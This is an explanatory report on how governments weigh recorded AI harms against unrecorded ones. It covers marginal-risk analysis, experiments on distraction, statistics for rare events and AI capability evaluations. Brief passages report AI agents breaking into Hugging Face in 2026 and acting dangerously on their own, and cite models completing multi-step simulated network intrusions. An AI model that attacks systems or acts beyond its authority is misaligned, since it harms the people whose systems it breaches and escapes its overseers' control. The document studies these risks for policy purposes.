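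The breach made the government pay more attention to AI agents, but it doesn't seem to have changed the administration's preference for voluntary measures. In June, a month before the breach, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could let the government examine their models before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a leader of the task force, said the public needed confidence in AI companies, or else "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. By his account, the task force's work was partly meant to prevent stricter regulation.

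The breach may still lead to a binding law. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the politics may now be more favourable. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Data centres are a separate issue from rogue agents, so the poll doesn't show how many voters cared about the breaches.

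### Does a track record speed up action?

The lags in the table can't settle this question. They depend on which event counts as the first harm and which rule counts as the first response, and four cases are too few for a reliable pattern. All four cases also attracted attention. A better test would include documented harms that led to no law.

It is more useful to compare political action before and after a single case. After the Grok scandal, European lawmakers added a ban to a bill that had lacked one. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, there was a bill in Congress. Both are good evidence that a dramatic case can speed up political action, although only the Grok case has so far led to a binding rule.

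Frequency seems to have much less influence. Scams are the largest category in the AI Incident Database editor's roundup described earlier, with twice as many entries as sexual abuse and harassment. But EU lawmakers didn't respond to the scams by adding a ban on voice-cloning tools. Voice cloning has many legitimate uses, so a ban would do far more harm.

Governments can act very quickly when a remedy is easy to adopt. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law restricting automated calls also covered AI voices. The commission didn't need a new law from Congress, and few respectable companies had reason to object.

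Identifiable victims probably help get laws passed as well. Adam Raine's parents and Megan Garcia could tell legislators what had happened to their children, but nobody can speak for a woman who doesn't know that software rejected her job application. Governments made the rules on biological weapons without any victims, though, so victims can't be necessary either. Those rules cost most businesses little, and some AI companies supported them.

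A record of past harm may affect how strict a rule is more than whether there is one. The EU banned nudification tools, while the binding rules on biological misuse mostly require developers to assess risks, document their work and report to the government. The agent breaches are an exception, since they are on record but have led only to voluntary measures at the federal level. Anthropic's draft bill would be another, because it would let a judge stop a model before it had harmed anyone.

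## What is the case for putting recorded harms first?

Governments have acted on some AI risks with a long record of harm and on others with none, so their practice doesn't settle which should come first. People who want to put recorded harms first give five main arguments. Some of these are reasons not to act on unrecorded risks at all, while others are only reasons to get better evidence before governments do anything costly.

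### Nobody can check forecasts of a catastrophe

1. A forecast is a sound basis for policy only if people can compare similar forecasts with what happened.
2. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.
3. Policymakers should therefore set priorities by harms with past cases, not by estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A farmer can then rely on her next forecast. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote of AI risk that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

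Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on risks to humanity's survival. They point out that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about an alien invasion, for example. They criticise forecasts about people and technology more than forecasts about purely physical systems. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path without any record of an asteroid destroying a city.

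But the lack of data weakens low estimates as well as high ones. A government that spends nothing on a risk treats it as negligible, and has no past data to support that either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

They can reply that they don't assume the risk is zero, but want policies that make sense over a range of estimates. For example, a hospital benefits from better computer security whether or not its next attacker uses AI. This is a good reason for governments not to base an expensive rule on a figure such as a 5% chance of extinction, but it doesn't justify ranking every recorded harm above every unrecorded one.

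Predictions about recorded harms are easier to check, though this advantage is smaller than the argument suggests. Nobody has a reliable total for deepfake fraud, but if an analyst predicts that reported losses will double next year, people can at least check her prediction, and she can learn from it if she was wrong.

### Rules on AI should target what AI adds

1. A rule on AI can prevent only the harm that AI adds to what people could already do.
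2. The rule also has costs, because it restricts useful products and research.
3. Governments should therefore regulate AI only where it adds enough harm to justify those costs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing this marginal risk. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and modify. One of their examples was sexual imagery made without the subject's consent:

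1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups use software to make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older techniques to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them. But people can run the software on their own computers.
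4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Users can adapt an open model to produce images of a particular person, and someone without Photoshop skills can then use it. They can also get round its safeguards easily. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them. But platforms and police can still go after models adapted for abuse, and after the images themselves.
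6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if developers make future models safe, people will go on misusing the old ones, and they can share the results on small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose.

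In reaching their conclusion about security flaws, they assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents don't refute that conclusion, because it was about open models and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. But the break-ins make the assumption look much less safe. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within two or three years.

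For many risks, nobody has made a good estimate. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Kapoor and colleagues say only that an incomplete study may be sound in what it covers but can't by itself show that the risk has risen. Casado's conclusion also requires assuming that the burden of proof falls on people who want a new rule, which the six steps don't establish.

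The deeper difficulty is deciding what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If a company releases any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the previous one, ten successive models could each pass and together raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a slippery slope. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies may also excuse their own recklessness by pointing to what they expect from competitors.

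A defender of marginal risk can answer that the baseline should stay fixed, for example at what people could do before chatbots, and that the increase should be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Regulators can also cap the total risk. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, however small the latest increase.

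With these changes, marginal risk is a sensible measure for fraud, hacking and other misuse, but it is less useful for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no non-AI baseline, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis and acknowledged that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

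### How strong should the evidence be?

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They recommended research on marginal risk for a wide range of harms, from discrimination to extreme risks. They didn't say how high the standard should be or which policies count as highly committal.

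Putting recorded harms first still leaves room to act before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues expected significantly more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted tests and monitoring that would give early warning of them. They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to particular conditions, including "specific model capabilities" as well as demonstrated harms, so a laboratory result could trigger a rule before anyone was hurt. Transformer compared the blueprint to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add safeguards once a model has a certain ability.

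The same 17 academics and three others published a longer article in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it doesn't stop governments from acting. He also acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance.

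Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of the relevant information and may not release it unless required to. Bommasani and colleagues can reply that their standard applies to highly committal policies, and that a duty to disclose test results need not be one. The *Science* article supports this reading, since it recommends that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about safety. The 2024 statement was more tentative, saying that transparency requirements would help but calling for further study of whom they should cover and what companies should reveal.

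Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 statement for hiding conflicts of interest. It listed only university affiliations, but five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl. In October 2024, a note was added to the statement that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the authors or the companies.

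The *Science* article disclosed much more. It listed Fei-Fei Li's position at World Labs, Ion Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Percy Liang's ties to Together AI. It also listed roles that Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta, but didn't say when those roles began. The criticism of the 2024 statement was fair, because a legislator reading it just before the decision on SB 1047 would have wanted to know who might gain from a delay. But that criticism doesn't show that the argument for strong evidence is wrong.

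### Known causes allow tested remedies

1. People can design a good remedy for a harm only if they know how it comes about.
2. Recorded cases show how a harm comes about, and later cases show whether the remedy worked.
3. Work on recorded harms is therefore more likely to succeed.

One example in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) is an investigation by US road-safety regulators into crashes involving cars with driver-assistance software. In many of the crashes, the software had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A manufacturer that knows this can make the car warn the driver sooner, then check whether crashes per mile fall.

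In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated hours of home care for over 19% of the disabled people in a public programme. Neither the state agency nor the software company found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. An obvious remedy is to let people appeal to a human reviewer without going to court.

However, the cause of a recorded harm is often unclear. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. In 48 of them, she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built to do harm, because outsiders seldom know which model was involved. The difference matters because better safeguards may help prevent misuse of ordinary systems but won't stop a developer who wants to cause harm.

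People may also know the cause of a harm and still lack a remedy. A voice-recognition program used to detect cheating flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain. Human reviewers should have seen that something was wrong, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government began deporting people. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much, a well-known bias. One possible remedy is to explain an AI system's output to its users, but she reports that this has made such biases worse in some studies.

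Regulators can also test some remedies for a harm that has never happened. An inspector could order a dangerous DNA sequence under a false name to see whether the supplier refuses. But the test would show only whether that supplier checks its orders, not whether an attacker would give up or go elsewhere. With car crashes, regulators can measure whether a remedy reduces the harm itself.

The effectiveness argument is therefore convincing for frequent harms that people can measure well. It is weaker for unfair hiring decisions, which are recorded but hard to count. Even when a remedy for a recorded harm is more likely to work, a less certain remedy for a much larger harm may be a better use of the money.

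### Does harm depend on how capable a model is?

Hoffmann also concludes that, to date, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many policies, including SB 1047, use computing power as a rough measure of capability, on the assumption that capability and risk are more closely linked. If Hoffmann is right, rules limited to the largest models will miss much of the harm.

She supports this claim with many cases involving simple, single-purpose systems. These include the Arkansas algorithm and a Starbucks scheduling program that gave workers constantly changing shifts and unpredictable incomes. In her view, how people design, test and deploy a system matters more than how powerful it is.

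But Hoffmann didn't calculate a correlation. She would have needed a measure of each system's capability, and often no outsider knew which model a system used. Her examples show that weak systems can do serious harm, but more capable systems could still do more harm per use. Courts, employers and welfare agencies have used simple systems for years, so these would appear often in the record even if each use carried little risk. Comparing the risk per use would again require a count of uses, which the record lacks.

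Her finding is even weaker evidence about future systems. Kitchen knives probably injure far more people than dynamite does, but that is no reason to stop licensing dynamite. Some abilities may also do little harm until they reach a certain level. An attacker may still fail if a model can guide him through only nine of ten necessary steps, but a model that can manage all ten could be much more dangerous. Incidents involving weaker models can't show what happens beyond that point.

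The attack on Hugging Face, nine months after Hoffmann's report, is a recorded harm that did depend on capability, since the chatbots of 2022 could not have carried it out. Hoffmann's evidence is a good reason to regulate hiring software and benefits algorithms, however simple they are. She objects to policies that concentrate on advanced models and neglect other systems. She doesn't propose exempting future, more capable models from rules, and her evidence would give little support for doing so.

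### Do present victims have a stronger claim?

1. People whom AI is already harming have a claim to help now.
2. Attention to speculative risks leaves less for them.
3. Governments and researchers should therefore put present harms first.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes it and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. A British House of Lords committee also warned that fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, although it couldn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and objects, on grounds of justice, that rich countries may try to reduce future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now, especially in poorer countries.

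Present victims have their strongest claim when they need redress. A woman needs someone to remove fake nude images of her that are spreading today, and nobody can owe compensation for an attack that hasn't happened. But most AI regulation aims to prevent harm. Rules against voice-cloning fraud and engineered pandemics both protect future victims, whom nobody can yet identify. Most people who would die in a pandemic next year are alive now. They have a claim to protection too, though its strength depends on how likely the pandemic is.

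The claim about attention is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

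Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much impact they would have, depending on the study.

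The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the ratings from the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
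|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some results would otherwise look significant by chance. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the only significant change in the table is a rise in concern.

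The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact deserves attention because it narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance and is what the distraction theory predicts. But it didn't recur in the larger third study, where the unadjusted P value was 0.45. That implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second study looks unlikely.

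These experiments measured opinions just after people read headlines. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but a minister has limited time and a funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

There is less evidence about institutions. At the AI conferences described earlier, the share of papers on ethics held steady while the share on safety grew. Safety research doesn't seem to have displaced ethics research, although the share on ethics might otherwise have grown.

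*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers another version of the argument, that talk of existential risk distracts people by increasing hype and investment in AI. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success increased both the investment and the fear. Attention to existential risk may still have taken some money or legislative time from present harms, but critics would need to show which programme lost money or time.

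### Some fears did not come true

1. People have made alarming predictions about AI that turned out to be wrong.
2. Present warnings about unrecorded harms may be no more reliable.
3. Policymakers should therefore give them little weight until the harm appears.

The usual example is the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying them. Many journalists and election officials feared that deepfakes would be widespread.

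Far fewer deepfakes appeared in elections than expected. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a study by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found 215 cases of deepfake disinformation in 50 countries with competitive national elections, or about four per country. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. In India, a researcher who studies WhatsApp estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Most of the fakes in India used simple editing or false captions.

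In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no deceptive intent in 39. They estimated what the deceptive content would have cost to make without AI and found that it would still have been cheap.

The fake Biden call in New Hampshire took 20 minutes and $1 to make, but PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest falsehoods late in the American campaign were about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, and AI was not the reason they spread.

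One could reply that the warnings worked. Regulators responded to the Biden call within weeks, and the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that, to limit legal and reputational risks, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent. This suggests that deterrence played a part. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people kept spreading fakes made without AI, which suggests they didn't need deepfakes.

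The counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and they don't measure how much each one influenced voters. A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had apparently been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. The World Economic Forum's ranking covered misinformation of every kind, so a low number of deepfakes doesn't refute it.

A single failed prediction doesn't show how often such warnings fail. The early warnings about chatbots and self-harm, and about AI agents acting dangerously on their own, did come true. To judge how much weight to give warnings about AI, someone would need to list those made in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and check how many came true.

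The election forecasts were right that deepfakes would become cheap and convincing, but wrong about who would use them most. Judging by the incident record, fraudsters have used them more than political campaigns have. Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, were closer to the truth than the World Economic Forum. They had considered what deepfakes would add for people who could already lie easily.

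## What can be inferred about a harm that has never happened?

A clean record is some evidence that a harm is unlikely. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many chances the harm has had to occur, and two simple formulas help measure it.

### Two rules for a clean record

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 50 times and no patient has died. If the operation killed 20% of patients, the chance of no deaths in 50 operations would be about 1 in 70,000. But if it killed 2%, the chance would be 36%, so her record can't rule out a death rate that low.

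The rule of three gives the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record:

1. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if it gives the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
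4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a surgeon has performed 50 operations without a complication, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the complication rate at 3/50, or 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged doctors to remember this rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. The paper gave the rule for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is too high for small numbers. If each year counts as one trial, the rule gives a limit of 30% after ten years without the harm, while the exact limit is 26%.

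The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, can be used to estimate the chance of harm in the next trial. It assumes that, before any trials, every value of p, the chance of harm per trial, is equally likely between 0 and 1. After n trials without harm, the rule weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of that record if p is the true risk. The weights add up to 1/(n + 1), and the weighted values of p add up to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second total by the first gives an average risk of 1/(n + 2), which is the estimated chance of harm in the next trial.

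| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact 95% limit | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 12% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The two rules differ mainly because one gives an upper limit and the other an average. Laplace's assumption gives a 95% upper limit of 24% after ten years without the harm, close to the 26% in the table.

Laplace's assumption implies that, before the first trial, the chance of harm is one half. That may be reasonable for a coin of unknown bias, but few people would say it about an engineered pandemic next year. By the end of 2026, four years had passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI-assisted pandemic, so Laplace's rule would put the chance for the following year at 17%. This figure is high because, with so short a record, it depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. A better estimate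 requires other evidence.

### The space shuttle

The American space shuttle fleet had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Someone who knew only that record could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 12% per flight.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

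The 24 safe flights were weak evidence for choosing between the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers', so the clean record was only 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate. After the loss on the 25th flight, the whole record was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'.

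NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1.5%. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. The final rate was far below 12%, as expected, because the rule of three gives an upper limit, not a forecast.

The engineers' estimate was better because people had evidence besides the shuttle's own losses. Every shuttle flight used two solid-fuel rockets, and NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of such rockets. Of those, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000.

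On some of the 24 successful flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Managers claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that NASA did not understand what was happening. Someone who counted only losses would have treated these flights as ordinary successes, which is a strong reason to record near misses, even if they stay out of the total for harm.

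### Why AI is harder

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook summary, points out that the rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and the probability stays constant. AI systems often meet neither condition.

Even for the shuttle, people can disagree about which trials to count. Casper and colleagues use the *Challenger* accident to warn that a long run of success can give engineers a false sense of security, but they count only *Challenger*'s own nine earlier launches. With nine flights, the upper limit on the chance of failure is 28%, compared with 12% for the fleet's 24. The fleet is the better choice because all the shuttles used the same kind of booster.

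This choice is much harder for AI because developers keep replacing their models. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. By that standard, every new model starts with no trials. That seems too strict, since a new model usually has a lot in common with the old one, but there is no accepted formula for how much of the old model's record should count toward the new one.

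As models become more capable, the old record becomes even less relevant. Earlier models may have caused no pandemic because they couldn't have helped anyone start one. If only the past year's models were capable enough, only one of the four years without such a pandemic counts as evidence, and the upper limit on the yearly chance rises from 53% to 95%.

The trials may not be independent either. A million people can use the same model in a week, but if it has a flaw that appears only when someone discovers a particular trick, their conversations are closer to one trial than to a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may be correlated, a run with no failures can sometimes give less confidence in the software than a run with a few. An unbroken run may be a sign that each result largely repeats the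 one before, in which case thousands of tests provide little more information than a handful.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that deployment can bring users, tasks and tools that were absent from testing. The chance of failure in use may therefore differ from the chance in testing, though the paper adds that these new conditions don't by themselves show that a system will fail.

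Showing that a failure is very rare would take too many trials even if the system never changed. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving software kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites research showing that road tests sometimes can't feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability. As a partial answer, it describes releasing the software in stages to limit the risk early on while the company collects evidence. This approach works best for harms that start small.

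### Failures that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a harm that somebody has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developers who don't know what to look for. After each test, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The limit remains statistically valid even if developers check it as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough.

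The method extends an old idea from statistics. If a biologist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her catch, she can estimate that the next one has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught. If she keeps catching species for the first time, there are probably many more to find.

Li and colleagues tried their method on 4,961 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. An AI model had identified the failures, and the researchers had grouped its descriptions into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random from this collection, so they could calculate the true chance of a new kind of failure and compare it with their limit. The true chance started at about 15% and fell slowly. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify with 95% confidence that this chance had dropped below 10%.

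By comparison, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.1% for 3,000 sessions without a failure. The coding agents' limit was much higher because they kept failing in new ways. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the failures into kinds. If every failure counts as a new kind, the chance of seeing a new kind never falls.

AI developers have one advantage over NASA because they can cheaply ask a model the same question thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a dangerous answer, even if the model nearly always refused. It then used the riskiest questions to forecast the risk from a much larger number of questions. When that number was a hundred times larger, the forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the true risk.

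Jones and colleagues' method is a bit like measuring how deep the erosion went instead of recording only whether the seal held. NASA also measured the depth and fitted a curve to the results, but Feynman criticised it for trusting that curve when some of the data missed it by a factor of two. Jones and colleagues did check their predictions against the larger sets of questions. However, they assumed that questions in real use come from the same distribution as the test questions, and an attacker has strong reason to choose questions that don't.

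### Rare disasters dominate the average

A harm is heavy-tailed if a few very large events account for most of the total damage. For such harms, past losses can be a very poor guide to the average loss, even when every past case has been recorded.

Suppose harm A causes 1,000 losses of $10,000 every year, or $10 million. Harm B has a 1% chance each year of causing a single loss of $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year, 100 times that of harm A. But there is about a 90% chance that B won't happen in ten years. If it doesn't, a careful analyst will find 10,000 cases of A over that period, costing $100 million, and none of B. If she ranks the two by recorded harm, she will put A first.

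In the other 10% of decades, the record overstates B. If B happens once, its recorded average is $10 billion a year, ten times the true expected loss. A ten-year record of B is therefore always badly wrong, and usually too low.

The next table shows how the comparison changes with B's yearly chance.

| B's yearly chance | B's expected yearly loss | Compared with A | Chance of ten years without B |
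|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 100 times as large | 90.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 10 times as large | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Equal | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | One-tenth as large | 99.99% |

Harm A should rank first on expected loss only if harm B's yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000. Ten years without B can't settle whether it is, because ten such years are only about 1.1 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1 in 100. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without B.

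Testing an AI system more doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how severe a failure is. They add that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm if an event too unlikely to detect could do unlimited harm.

Even when the harm has a limit, a long run of tests without a failure can leave a large expected loss possible. Suppose the worst possible failure would cost $100 billion, and a developer runs 3 million independent test sessions without seeing it. The upper limit on its probability is then 1 in a million per session, so the expected loss could still be as high as $100,000 per session. The true figure may be far lower, but to show that, the developer would need evidence about how the failure could happen and what would prevent it.

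### Can survivors trust their own record?

A harm that kills everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the past will therefore underestimate the risk of such events. Their main examples were natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic supereruptions.

Suppose a supereruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leaving human survivors. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, an eruption happens on 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times higher.

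Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical frequency of eruptions can be used without adjusting it upwards. Survivors of a dangerous world tend to see few eruptions, which makes the risk look lower than it is. But a dangerous world seldom has survivors, so the fact that life has lasted so long is evidence that the risk is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel.

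Now suppose a million planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and another million each have a 9% chance (exactly 1 in 11). Each eruption again has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. After 11 periods, people are still alive on about 1,400 of the dangerous planets and 391,000 of the safer ones. Of these, about 540 dangerous planets (39%) and 38,600 safer ones (10%) have had exactly one eruption. Someone who finds exactly one eruption in her planet's history, and knows nothing else about which group it belongs to, should think it about 70 times more likely that she lives on a safer planet than on a dangerous one.

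Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on the eruptions. She could obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that the risk is low. Thomas sees no reason why people on Earth, who know the same facts, should conclude otherwise.

I find it hard to see a flaw in that comparison

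## What evidence can be had before a harm occurs?

Researchers can gather evidence about a kind of disaster before it first happens. They can test what AI models are able to do, run experiments on people who use them, study near misses and ask experts for estimates.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would be dangerous in the real world. Some of the most detailed public ones concern hacking and come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023.

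In AISI's simpler tests, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built simulated company networks. The first, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second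 network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

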